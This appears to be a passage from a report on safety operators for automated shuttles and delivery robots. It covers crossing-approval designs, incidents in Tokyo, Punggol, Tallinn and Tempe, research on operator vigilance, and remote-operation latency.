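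Much depends on whether the operator's approval adds to the software's judgement or replaces it. In an invented example, a shuttle approaches a crossing 10,000 times, and somebody is crossing or about to cross on 500 of those approaches. The software alone would wrongly go in 10 of the 500.

With a veto, an operator who misses one wrong move in seven, as drivers did in one of the simulator studies described earlier, lets through 1.4 of the 10. With confirmation, an operator who looks deliberately might wrongly approve only one move in 50. If the shuttle sets off only when the software and the operator both judge the way clear, that leaves 0.2 wrong moves. But if the operator's approval overrides the software, the operator is the only check on all 500 occasions and sends the shuttle off wrongly 10 times, the same number as with no operator.

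The real figure for the combined check would be worse than 0.2, because the same parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the sensors and the operator. The comparison still suggests that designers should always require human approval for the vehicle to move, but never let it move on that approval alone.

Requiring both the operator and the software to agree can leave the shuttle blocking a junction. Operators often want to override the software because it is stuck, perhaps waiting for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and in that case the button does nothing. The operator can then switch to manual driving, which takes longer and makes it obvious that a human has taken on the whole task.

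Confirmation also takes time. If each stop and restart takes 10 s, 20 crossings add more than three minutes to a run. Every stop also risks a rear-end collision, as happened in Kumamoto when a regular bus hit a shuttle. After hundreds of approvals without incident, the operator may start pressing the button out of habit.

Speed control, unlike a button, lets an operator edge forward half a metre to see past a parked car and let pedestrians see the front of the shuttle, then wait again. But speed control also brings the risks of shared control that led to several of the accidents in the Japanese casebook.

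With manual driving, one person is responsible for the whole crossing. The safety operator should take over well before it and hand back control well after it. However, the trial then produces no direct evidence of how the automated driving system handles crossings, although collecting that evidence is often the trial's purpose. An operating company can recover some of it by running the software in the background and comparing the planned moves with what the driver did.

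### The e-Palette collision, 26 August 2021

The best-known failure of a human approval at a crossing happened in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics, where Toyota's electric e-Palette pods carried athletes with an operator on board. One pod hit a visually impaired pedestrian at a crossing, and all the pods stopped running (Toyota, 2021).

The pedestrian was Aramitsu Kitazono, a member of Japan's judo team. He had cuts and bruises and could not compete in his 81 kg category, according to BBC News' *Tokyo 2020*.

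In a longer analysis on 30 August, Toyota (2021) set out what the vehicle and its operator had done:

1. The pod was turning right at a junction without traffic lights. It detected a person in the junction and stopped.
2. The operator judged that it was safe to continue and started the pod again.
3. The operator checked the surroundings and began to slow the pod manually.
4. The sensors detected a pedestrian coming towards the junction, and the automatic braking came on. The operator also applied the emergency brakes.
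5. The pod hit Kitazono, who was walking alone, before it came to a complete stop.

Toyota did not give the speed or the distances, so nobody outside the investigation can work out how much sooner the pod would have had to brake. The sequence shows that the pod had already stopped for somebody, and that a person then decided to set it moving again.

Toyota's analysis doesn't identify who the pod first stopped for. If it was Kitazono, the operator misread what he would do. If it was somebody else, such as one of the guides working in the junction, the operator may have watched that person move clear and missed Kitazono approaching. The second mistake is easy to make, because the reason for stopping seems to be gone once the first person has moved away. An operator should look all round again before every restart, as if arriving at the junction for the first time.

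A blind pedestrian who hears a vehicle stop could reasonably think it is letting them cross, while the operator sees them standing still and decides to drive on. Toyota's account does not establish that this happened to Kitazono, but it can happen whenever a vehicle stops, waits and restarts near blind pedestrians.

The pods were back in service at 15:00 on 31 August, five days after the collision. By then Toyota had changed several things at once:

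- Operators now controlled acceleration, deceleration and stopping manually.
- Each pod carried more crew. BBC News put the number of safety staff at two instead of one.
- The sounds that warned of an approaching pod were louder.
- The number of guides at junctions rose from 6 to over 20.
- Operators and guides had extra training, and the organisers carried out test runs before reopening the service.

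The first change put the pods' speed under human instead of automated control, with the software presumably still steering. This would not necessarily have prevented the collision, because a human had already decided to restart. It does help a little, because an operator controlling the speed has a hand on the control and can brake sooner.

A second crew member addresses the misjudgement more directly, if the two divide the view. One can watch the left and the other the right, and the pod moves only after both have said "clear". Without such a rule, each may assume that the other has looked.

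Louder warnings help a blind pedestrian to notice a pod and judge where it is, but not to know whether the pod will wait or go. A distinct sound just before the pod moves off would be more useful at a crossing, if pedestrians knew what it meant.

It's impossible to tell which of these measures worked, or whether any did, because Toyota introduced them together and the Paralympics closed on 5 September, less than a week after the restart. Toyota's chief executive, Akio Toyoda, drew a broader conclusion, telling the public that autonomous vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads".

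### Guides at the junction

Two guides were on duty at the junction where the pod hit Kitazono. Toyota concluded that two people could not keep track of all the pedestrians and vehicles moving in several directions, and that guides and operators had no adequate way to coordinate. Even a simple crossroads has 12 possible vehicle movements and eight streams of pedestrians, two on each arm.

The revised plan assigned some guides to vehicles and others to pedestrians, and asked them to signal when to stop and go, as traffic lights do. With this split, no guide has to watch in two directions at once, but it creates a new risk that one guide will wave a pod forward while another sends a pedestrian across.

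Traffic lights hold everyone for a few seconds between one green and the next so that the crossing can clear. Guides can do the same if they follow a fixed order. The pedestrian guides first stop people at the kerb and wait until the crossing is empty. A slow walker takes about 7 s to cross a 7 m road. Once the crossing is empty, they tell the vehicle guide, who signals to the operator. The operator still checks the road and can refuse to proceed. Blind pedestrians can't see a raised hand, so the pedestrian guides also have to speak or offer an arm.

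Posting guides at junctions can work well in a closed village for a few weeks. On an ordinary route, a service that needed them at every junction would employ more guides than on-board operators. Guides might still make sense at a school gate at closing time or a stadium exit, where the crowds are predictable and short-lived.

### Punggol, 5 November 2026

In Punggol, a shuttle and its operator avoided hitting a child, but the shuttle did not give way to her. The shuttle belonged to the ride-hailing company Grab, which runs two of the district's shuttle routes with technology from the Chinese developer WeRide. Grab was testing it on a new route for an on-demand service.

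According to *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), the shuttle was turning left at a green light while the pedestrians' light was also green. A woman and a girl had been standing still at the crossing. According to *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (AsiaOne, 2026), the girl stepped out about five seconds after the light changed, and the crossing was clear when the shuttle began its turn.

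According to the Land Transport Authority's preliminary data, the shuttle had detected the two pedestrians and was tracking them continuously. When the girl started to cross, it braked and steered to the right, away from her. The safety operator then took over, kept braking and steered clear. In the video, the girl stops, the shuttle passes in front of her, and the woman pulls her back.

The sensors therefore worked, and the problem was how the software used their data. It continued a turn across a pedestrian crossing while the pedestrian signal was green and two people were standing at the edge. Drivers turning at such a junction normally have to give way to anyone who crosses, so two people at the kerb are a good reason to wait, even if they have not moved for several seconds.

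The operator's part is harder to assess. The operator took over after the shuttle had begun to swerve and continued the same manoeuvre. This was probably the best choice left, since a sudden change of direction could have put the shuttle back on course for the girl. The time to veto the manoeuvre was earlier, at the start of the turn, but the shuttle was doing nothing unusual then. The girl also helped by stopping, and it is impossible to tell from the video whether the shuttle would have missed her if she had kept walking.

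A confirmation duty might not have changed much, because an operator who saw an empty crossing and two motionless pedestrians could easily have pressed "go". A software rule would be more dependable. The shuttle could wait while the pedestrian light is green and someone is standing at the kerb. At many junctions, it could then complete the turn after the pedestrian light goes red. If waiting would block the road, it could drive past slowly. At 5 km/h, software that responds in 0.3 s can stop the shuttle in about 0.7 m, compared with 6.8 m at 20 km/h.

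The authority directed Grab to stop testing at such junctions until it had finished investigating. It also said it would review "whether the response to such scenarios should be adjusted", Chen reported. Grab said safety was its top priority and that it was reviewing the incident with the authority and WeRide. Neither had announced a final conclusion by early December.

The authority's first quarterly report on automated vehicles, published on 4 December, covers three incidents from July to September and four from October to 3 December, none of which caused an injury. *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the vehicles were not at fault in two of the seven, and that the authority is working on corrective measures for the others. *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (Lim, 2026) reports that the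 authority considered two of the incidents to be breaches of traffic rules. A near-collision at a crossing in November would fall in the last group of four, which the authority is still investigating.

Grab's shuttles covered 123,000 km in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026). All of Singapore's automated vehicles together covered 98,700 km from July to September, the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported, with one incident per 33,000 km. That rate is a poor measure of safety at crossings, since a shuttle can drive a long way without meeting anyone who wants to cross. The number of turns made with a pedestrian waiting or crossing would be a much better denominator.

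Lianhe Zaobao also reported that 98% of 2,330 passengers surveyed felt safe on board. The authority would learn more about crossings by surveying pedestrians.

### Tallinn, 26 October 2026

A delivery robot has no operator on board, so anyone who approves or vetoes its crossings must do so from elsewhere. Around 6 pm on a Monday, a robot that Starship Technologies was operating for the delivery company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, but the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the bus company, Tallinn Transport, said up to nine people were injured.

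Starship blamed the misread signal on the lighting after dark, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. While it investigated, it routed its robots away from the junction. Tallinn Transport alleged that the robot left before the police arrived, but Starship said its data showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes.

Whether a remote operator was watching the robot, or had approved the crossing, remains an open question. The Machine Record mentions no such person in its summary of the press reports. The answer would determine the remedy:

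- If nobody was watching, the software was the only safeguard, and Starship would need a more reliable way to read the signal or a human check at that crossing.
- If somebody was watching but had not been asked, they had a veto and did not use it in time.
- If somebody had approved the crossing, they may have been looking at the same confusing lights through the robot's camera, and a second opinion based on the same picture adds little.

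The operator has to veto a crossing before a slow robot leaves the kerb. At 6 km/h, a robot takes 6 s to cross a 10 m road. If a remote operator notices the red light when the robot is halfway across, stopping leaves it in front of the traffic, and carrying on or turning back may be safer. The bus passengers were harmed mainly by the hard braking, so a robot can cause injuries even when a bus narrowly misses it.

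Reading a traffic light is much simpler than judging a pedestrian's intention, and engineers can make it less dependent on a camera. A map can store the exact position of each signal, so the software ignores an advertisement next to it. Some traffic lights can also transmit their state by radio. If the camera reading differs from the transmitted state, the robot should wait.

### Putting a crossing duty into words

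Organisations' instructions for crossings vary in how much they leave to the operator. MultiCAV required operators to drive manually at one bridge, which was easy to follow and check because the duty applied to a specific place. Toyota's revised rule applied throughout the athletes' village and specified the controls that the operator had to use. Kumamoto told operators to steer manually where traffic required it, which left them to make the hardest judgement on the spot.

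Singapore's direction to Grab temporarily bans testing at certain junctions. The phrase "such junctions" could mean every signalled left turn with a pedestrian crossing, or only those where vehicles and pedestrians have a green light at the same time. The wider reading would be easier to enforce, but it might close much of the route to testing.

A permit that requires confirmation should specify the crossings, what the operator must check before approving, how long the approval lasts, and whether the vehicle can still stay stopped after approval. A permit that requires manual driving instead should mark the points on the route where the operator takes over and hands back control, well away from the crossing. The data recorder needs to log each approval and what the sensors had detected at that moment.

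### Railway level crossings

At a level crossing, the operator has to make sure that the shuttle enters only if it can get all the way across. This involves no eye contact and very little judgement of intention, because a train cannot give way.

A 6 m shuttle that starts from a stop line and has to travel 18 m before its rear is clear of the tracks would need a little over 8 s if it accelerated at 0.8 m/s² to 10 km/h. A train at 100 km/h covers about 230 m in that time and would need about 390 m to stop if it braked at 1 m/s². A shuttle that stops on the tracks because of a plastic bag or a queue on the far side is in far more danger than it would be almost anywhere else on its route.

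Requiring the operator to approve each crossing works better than letting the shuttle cross unless the operator stops it. The operator checks the signals, the barriers and the space beyond the tracks before approving, and the shuttle stays stopped if the signals are against it, even with approval. The usual advice to stop when in doubt applies only before the stop line. Past that line, an emergency stop could leave the shuttle in front of a train, so the operator needs a way to drive it clear. If the shuttle won't move, the operator should get the passengers out and away from the tracks before calling the railway.

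## Staying attentive, and what else a safety operator may do

Checking a crossing takes a few seconds, but the safety operator has to stay attentive for hours to be ready for those seconds. People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also come to expect a machine that has always worked to keep working, which is known as over-reliance or automation complacency. An operator whose vigilance has faded may not notice a pedestrian, while an over-reliant one sees her but waits for the shuttle to brake.

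### Attention fades within half an hour

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his classic experiment on vigilance, observers watched for occasional double jumps by a clock-like hand that otherwise moved in regular steps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

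Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same effect in a simulated automated car. Their participants' only task was to watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

The same team then tested 60 more drivers. The simulated car drove itself through fog at 60 mph (97 km/h), passing another car at a junction every two or four seconds. Each was visible for about a third of a second. Participants had to press a button when they saw a car sticking out into their lane, which about one in 19 did. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first 10 minutes, the success rate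 was at best about 88%. Most of the decline came between the first 10 minutes and the second.

These percentages don't transfer directly to shuttles. A shuttle operator usually has a hazard in view for much longer than a third of a second. But the participants knew exactly what to look for and met at least eight dangerous cars every 10 minutes, whereas an operator may go weeks without a dangerous failure. The timing of the decline is more useful. If an operator's attention follows a similar course, it will have faded well before the end of a single run in Punggol, which takes 35 to 55 minutes.

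False alarms also became rarer in the 60-driver experiment, so some participants may have become more reluctant to press the button as well as worse at seeing the danger. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a dispute over how much of the vigilance decrement comes from such reluctance. Some researchers attribute most of it to people responding more cautiously as their motivation and effort change, while several recent studies also found more lapses of attention.

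The answer affects how an employer should train operators. A rule such as MultiCAV's "if in doubt, take back control" can help an operator who sees a problem and hesitates, but not one whose mind has wandered. The MultiCAV operator who let the bus drift towards the white line had apparently seen the problem and chosen to wait.

Manual driving also requires watching for rare events over long periods, but it seems to hold attention better. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) report that the *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared ordinary driving with supervising a car that controlled its own steering and speed. Most drivers responded early to hazards when driving, but tended to wait and react when supervising. A bus driver who has anticipated hazards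 well for 15 years may therefore do so less well when supervising an automated vehicle.

### Too little to do, or too much

Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline in attention. One is that people get bored, in which case an operator might benefit from extra tasks. The other is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them, in which case extra tasks would make the problem worse.

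The 60-driver experiment supports the second explanation. Participants detected fewer dangerous cars when cars appeared more often, or when they could not predict which side of the road to watch. But *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, published in 2025, reports two experiments that support both explanations and add a third, that people also weigh whether the task is worth the effort. For about 12 minutes, participants tracked a target in a driving task while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Different measures of their performance began to decline at different times, especially when the signals came quickly.

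A shuttle operator can have too little to do and too much to do on the same run. On an empty road through a business park, there is almost nothing to respond to. Outside a school at the end of the day, there is more going on than one person can follow. A short conversation might do no harm on the empty road, and could even help, but outside the school the operator has no attention to spare for it.

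### Seeing the object and still hitting it

Victor and colleagues (2018) showed in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that keeping an operator's eyes on the road is not enough. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom faced the situation below. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed those drivers' responses in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

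Each driver supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes on a track near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo behaved like a reliable automated car, although a person in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers had told drivers that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they must intervene when necessary. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. At the end of the drive, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 3 s ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

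Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite what the researchers had told them. The researchers had required 30 of the 76 to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this did not affect how quickly they responded or how often they crashed.

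Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit a garbage bag may have reported high trust partly to explain the crash. The result is still hard to dismiss because drivers with high trust who avoided the object also tended to respond later than drivers with low trust.

An operator has more time to correct a mistaken expectation at shuttle speeds. The object appeared about 60 m ahead, a distance that a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h takes 11 s to cover. Shuttle operators also see their vehicles get stuck or lose a signal every few hours, as on Treasure Island, which probably reminds them not to trust the automation too much. These reminders will become rarer as the vehicles improve.

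### A better vehicle and a less attentive operator

If a vehicle makes a dangerous error every H hours, and the operator misses a share m of those errors, nobody handles an error once every H/m hours. The numbers in this table are assumptions to show how the two quantities interact:

| Hours between dangerous failures | Share the operator misses | Hours between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2,000 |
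| 1,000 | 30% | 3,333 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row the vehicle is ten times better than in the first, but the service is only 1.7 times safer because the operator is less attentive. If the operator misses half of the failures, the improvement disappears. In the last row the operator catches nothing, but the vehicle is so reliable that the service is still safer than in any other row.

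The most difficult stage is therefore the middle one, when the vehicle fails too rarely to keep the operator alert but still too often to run without one. The assumed 30% is close to the share of drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg track, but that experiment did not vary how often the automation failed. The table is not a forecast for any particular shuttle.

Singapore's figures give a rough idea of how rare the events have become. Xinhua reported that the city's 24 automated passenger vehicles covered about 183,600 km in the first nine months of 2026. At an average of 15 km/h, that is about 12,000 hours of driving, and the city's rate of one reported incident per 33,000 km is one every 2,200 hours. An operator who supervises for 30 hours a week would go about 17 months between incidents, so many operators could finish their first year without being involved in one. Dangerous errors must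 be more frequent, because an error that an operator catches in time may never become a reported incident.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The leading case on an inattentive safety driver involved a test car at ordinary road speed, not a low-speed shuttle. One night in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing in automated mode was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

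The NTSB found that the automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver looked down about 6 s before the impact and looked up about 1 s before it. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road.

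The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It also criticised her employer, Uber, which had a policy against using phones and a camera pointing at the driver, but whose managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had originally put two people in each car, then removed the second a few months before the crash. The remaining driver also had to monitor messages on a dashboard screen and mark events for engineers to review, so the job required her to look away from the road.

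According to the NTSB, Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Afterwards Uber brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

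In the Uber crash, 6 s passed between the driver's last glance down and the collision. A shuttle at 20 km/h covers 33 m in that time, which is less than a third of the distance the Uber car covered but enough to pass several parked cars and a crossing.

### Rules on screens, alcohol and hours

British law forbids drivers to look at a display while driving unless it shows information relevant to the journey, such as a route. In the 2023 version of its code of practice, the Department for Transport stated that this law still applies in automated mode. It also told companies to have clear rules on alcohol and drugs that went beyond the legal limits.

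A ban on private phones is easy to write but doesn't remove the reasons people use them. *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures*, a University of Leeds study of "non-driving-related tasks", lists boredom, complacency and trust in the automation as possible reasons why drivers do other things while the car drives. All three are common among shuttle operators. Locking phones away before a shift would work better than relying on willpower, provided the operator has another way to call for help.

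The use of work screens needs a limit too. The law may well allow the operator to look at a tablet that shows fault codes, because it is relevant to the journey, but reading it takes just as much attention as reading a private message. Messages that don't affect the next few seconds of driving can wait until the next stop.

The code left working hours largely to each company. It suggested limits on an operator's daily hours and on the length of each trial session, and told companies to consult the ordinary rules on drivers' hours. For bus drivers on local routes, those rules allow five and a half hours of driving before a 30-minute break. They are meant to prevent fatigue, which builds up over hours and depends heavily on sleep, but they cannot prevent a decline in vigilance that appears within the first half-hour.

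Fatigue makes it harder to stay attentive, and shuttle timetables can contribute to it. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, cites inspections of how companies manage train drivers' fatigue. The inspectors identified repetitive routes, very short turnaround times and badly timed meal breaks as factors that might affect its onset. A shuttle on a short loop repeats the same route, and its timetable may leave only a few minutes between trips.

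A separate guide, BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021), covers how to select and train safety operators, test their skills, give them refresher courses and monitor them as their employer. According to BSI's summary, it applies to operators who are inside the vehicle, or outside it with the vehicle always in sight, so a company that moves its operators to a control room cannot rely on it alone. The guide's references include health and safety regulations and the rules on professional drivers' qualifications, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards. This suggests treating attention as a working condition that the employer has to manage, as well as a duty of the operator.

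### Sitting, standing and talking

Britain's code also advised operators to keep looking where an ordinary driver would look, to avoid distracting other drivers. This is easy from a driver's seat, but an attendant who stands among the passengers will naturally turn to face whoever is speaking, leaving nobody watching the road.

In a 2019 London trial led by the transport research company TRL, the safety driver had to be in the driver's seat whenever the vehicle was moving. The route was less than a mile long, with a speed limit of 5 mph (8 km/h). TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) lists driver distraction and fatigue among the trial's main risks. The crew could suspend or abort an automated session under criteria they had agreed beforehand. If such criteria include tiredness, an operator can ask for a break without having to argue about it on the road.

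Sitting gives an operator a fixed view and a seat belt, but it makes it easier to drift off. Grab's advertisement for the job in Singapore, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Operator*, warns applicants that they will sit for extended periods. It puts 80% of the work on the road and 20% in the depot, which in an eight-hour day would mean almost six and a half hours on the road. Depot work can give operators a break from watching if the company spreads it through the day instead of putting it all at the start and end.

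Conversation is harder to regulate than posture. British rules restrict what bus drivers may talk about while the bus is moving. A complete ban would be difficult to enforce on a small shuttle and would leave a worried passenger without an answer. A better model is the airline rule that pilots flying below 10,000 feet may not do or discuss anything unnecessary for the safe operation of the aircraft. A shuttle company could mark similar stretches on its route, such as junctions, school gates and blind corners, where the operator answers nobody except in an emergency. A sign by the operator's seat would explain the silence to passengers.

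### Looking after passengers and recording faults

Operators in Singapore object to the idea that they "sit there and do nothing", a phrase from the headline of CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). Their responsibilities include giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive from the left-hand seat. Driving from that seat is harder because Singapore drives on the left, so the operator sits on the kerb side and has a poorer view of oncoming traffic when the shuttle pulls out round a parked van.

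The transport company ComfortDelGro also runs shuttles in Punggol. Its safety operators inspect the vehicle before and after each run, work with field teams to resolve problems, and record performance data and anomalies, according to the company's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026).

The inspections happen while the vehicle is parked, so they don't distract the operator from the road, but documenting an anomaly can. Just after a shuttle brakes for no obvious reason, the operator should be watching what it does next, even though the details are freshest then and the operator is most tempted to write them down. A button that marks the time in the vehicle's log would let the operator keep watching and add a description at the next stop.

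Passengers create a similar conflict. They may ask whether this is the right shuttle, need a ramp for a wheelchair or have trouble with a ticket, and helping them is part of the operator's job if the job includes hosting. But if the operator looks round at a passenger for 2 s, a shuttle moving at 20 km/h travels 11 m, which is more than the distance to the obstacle in the earlier stopping examples.

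Attending to passengers can greatly reduce safety even if it takes little of the operator's time. Suppose an operator normally misses 5% of dangerous failures but is occupied with passengers for 10% of the time that the shuttle is moving. If the operator misses every failure during that 10%, the total share missed is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, nearly three times the normal share. This assumption is somewhat pessimistic, since hard braking or a passenger's shout would alert the operator to some of those failures. Even so, if a safety case describes the operator as watching "at all times", the operator should not also sell tickets while the shuttle is moving.

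The operator can do most hosting while the shuttle is stopped. The operator applies the parking brake, handles the doors and the ramp, returns to the controls and confirms that the shuttle can leave. The software should not start the shuttle on a timer while the operator is still on the pavement. On a Punggol route with seven stops, an extra 20 seconds at each stop would add 2 minutes and 20 seconds to a run of at least 35 minutes. Selling tickets before boarding would save some of that time.

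In TRL's London trial, other people did much of this work. Marshals along the route answered questions from the public, a steward in the front passenger seat recorded incidents, and a software engineer in the back monitored the vehicle's systems. The safety driver could therefore watch the road, but the crew took up three of the minibus's seven seats.

### Cameras and confirmation buttons

A camera that tracks the operator's eyes could probably have prevented the Tempe crash if a person or software had acted on what it showed. The 2023 British code expected companies to have a process for monitoring operators' awareness and recording distraction, particularly just before a transfer of control. A recording that managers can review later meets part of that expectation, but it doesn't protect pedestrians during the recorded trip.

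Cameras are less effective at detecting over-reliance. In the Gothenburg experiments, the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Victor and colleagues concluded that attention partly means understanding that one has to act, which eye trackers don't measure directly.

A longer record of an operator's behaviour may be more useful than an alarm. Pipkorn and colleagues recount that when researchers reviewed the 30 minutes before the object appeared, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Other warning signs were a gaze that stayed fixed on the centre of the road and slow responses to reminders. An employer could look for such patterns over weeks and offer extra training. It would first need to know how many careful operators show the same patterns,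 or it would take some of them off the road by mistake.

Software might eventually be able to tell whether an operator's mind is wandering or the operator is tired. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links the two states to different eye movements during a supervisory task. Telling them apart would help an employer decide whether to give the operator a break or more to do.

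Railways have used a simpler method for decades. A train driver has to keep a pedal pressed or acknowledge a signal at intervals, and the train brakes if the driver stops responding. However, *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) notes that drivers can learn to respond so automatically that they keep doing it even when their vigilance and awareness of the situation have declined. Such a device is good at detecting an operator who has collapsed, which makes it useful on a shuttle with one member of staff, but it cannot establish that the operator has noticed a hazard such as a child by the kerb.

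With any sensor, how the vehicle responds to an inattentive operator matters as much as detecting the inattention. If an operator looks away for too long, a sound may bring their eyes back to the road, but they still need time to understand the scene. The shuttle could also slow to 10 km/h, a speed at which even a late response is usually enough, and stay there until the operator has watched the road for several seconds.

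### A second person and shorter turns

A second operator can catch what the first one misses. If each independently misses 30% of dangerous failures, the pair misses only 9%. But they look through the same windows and may both be tired by the end of the shift. If half of each operator's misses come from causes that affect both, the pair misses about 18%. Each may also watch less carefully because the other is there, which could reduce the benefit further.

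In its safety case, TRL did not measure how many dangers the extra staff caught. The effect of Toyota's second crew member is also unclear, because Toyota changed so much else at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Uber's decision to remove the second operator had made the company's weak oversight worse, but a single crash cannot show how much a second person helps.

The second person may be most useful as a host. One person watches the road and has the controls, while the other deals with passengers, tickets and the fault log. The two can swap at the end of each run. This prevents the lapses caused by hosting and gives each person regular breaks from watching, for the same wages as if both watched the road.

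Shorter turns at the controls would probably help more than a shorter shift. Cutting a shift from eight hours to six should reduce fatigue, but if the timing in the experiments holds, vigilance will already have declined in the first half-hour of either shift. Greenlee and colleagues measured the decline over an unbroken 40 minutes but not the recovery, so their experiments don't establish how long operators should spend away from the controls. A company could try different lengths of time away and compare how many staged hazards its operators detect.

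### Planted test events

Airports already use staged hazards to check whether security staff are paying attention. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. Screeners therefore see dangerous items more often than they really occur, and they find out at once when they miss an inserted one.

A shuttle company has to be more careful, since making the vehicle ignore a real pedestrian would be indefensible. On a closed course, it can send the shuttle towards a foam dummy with automatic braking switched off and a second person ready to stop the shuttle. In passenger service, staff could place a dummy behind a fence, where it poses no danger to the shuttle, and the operator would press a button on seeing it. The dummies should look like people and appear in different places, or operators will learn to spot the dummies instead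 of the hazards.

The on-road test measures only whether operators notice things, while the closed course tests both that and whether they would stop the vehicle. The closed course also addresses the mistaken expectation behind the Gothenburg crashes, that the shuttle would brake, more directly than a classroom can, because an operator who has watched the shuttle drive into a dummy knows that it might not.

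Twenty test events are enough to separate very good operators from poor ones. If a company gave extra training to anyone who missed three or more, an operator who misses 30% of events would have about a 96% chance of getting it, while one who misses 5% would have less than an 8% chance of getting it unnecessarily. The company could split the events between the first and last ten minutes of runs to find out whether its operators' attention fades and how soon they need relief.

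## Supervising from a distance: delay, view and lost connections

Moving the safety operator to a control room eases some of these attention problems, because a tired operator can hand over to a colleague while the shuttle keeps running. But a remote operator sees the road through cameras, with a delay, and only while the connection lasts. How much these limits matter depends on whether the operator is watching the shuttle, responding to its requests for help or driving it.

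### From the camera to the wheels

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle that a remote operator is watching. Before the operator can see her, a camera captures the scene, an on-board computer compresses the image to fit a mobile connection, and the network carries it to the control room, where another computer decompresses it and a screen displays it. The operator's command then goes back over the network to the shuttle, where a motor turns the steering or the brakes come on.

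Engineers call the delay in the first half of this loop glass-to-glass latency, because it runs from the glass of the camera lens to the glass of the screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the delay in the second half, from the movement of the operator's control to the movement of the vehicle. Many published figures cover only one half, or only the network, so a system with "50 ms latency" may take ten times as long to complete the whole loop.

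Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both halves on a real car in a Luxembourg car park. Gyroscopes on the remote steering wheel and the car's own wheel recorded when each began to turn. The car's movement lit an LED in front of its camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen picked up the flash. The median total was 516 ms on a commercial 4G network and 498 ms on 5G. On 5G, the average delay came from these steps:

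| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing and compressing the image | 39 ms |
| Network, car to operator | 15 ms |
| Decompressing the image | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command at both ends | 20 ms |
| Network, operator to car | 10 ms |
| Turning the car's steering | 270 ms |

The camera and the steering take up nearly 400 of the 500 ms, although the team estimated both by subtracting the other steps from the total. The network adds only 25 ms, so a faster network would hardly help this car, but a better camera or steering motor could help a great deal. The car stood still during the test, so the team could not measure how the delay varies along a route.

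A stop command avoids the slowest step, which is turning the steering. The other steps take a total of about 0.23 s, from an event in front of the camera until the command reaches the brakes.

An earlier trial by some of the same researchers shows how much the delay can vary. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary 5G phone as the car's modem. Glass-to-glass latency averaged 202 ms, but individual readings ranged from about 150 ms to over 300 ms, with a measurement error of around 50 ms. A command and its reply took 47 ms on average and occasionally 120 ms. The steering sometimes lagged by as much as 750 ms. The team judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

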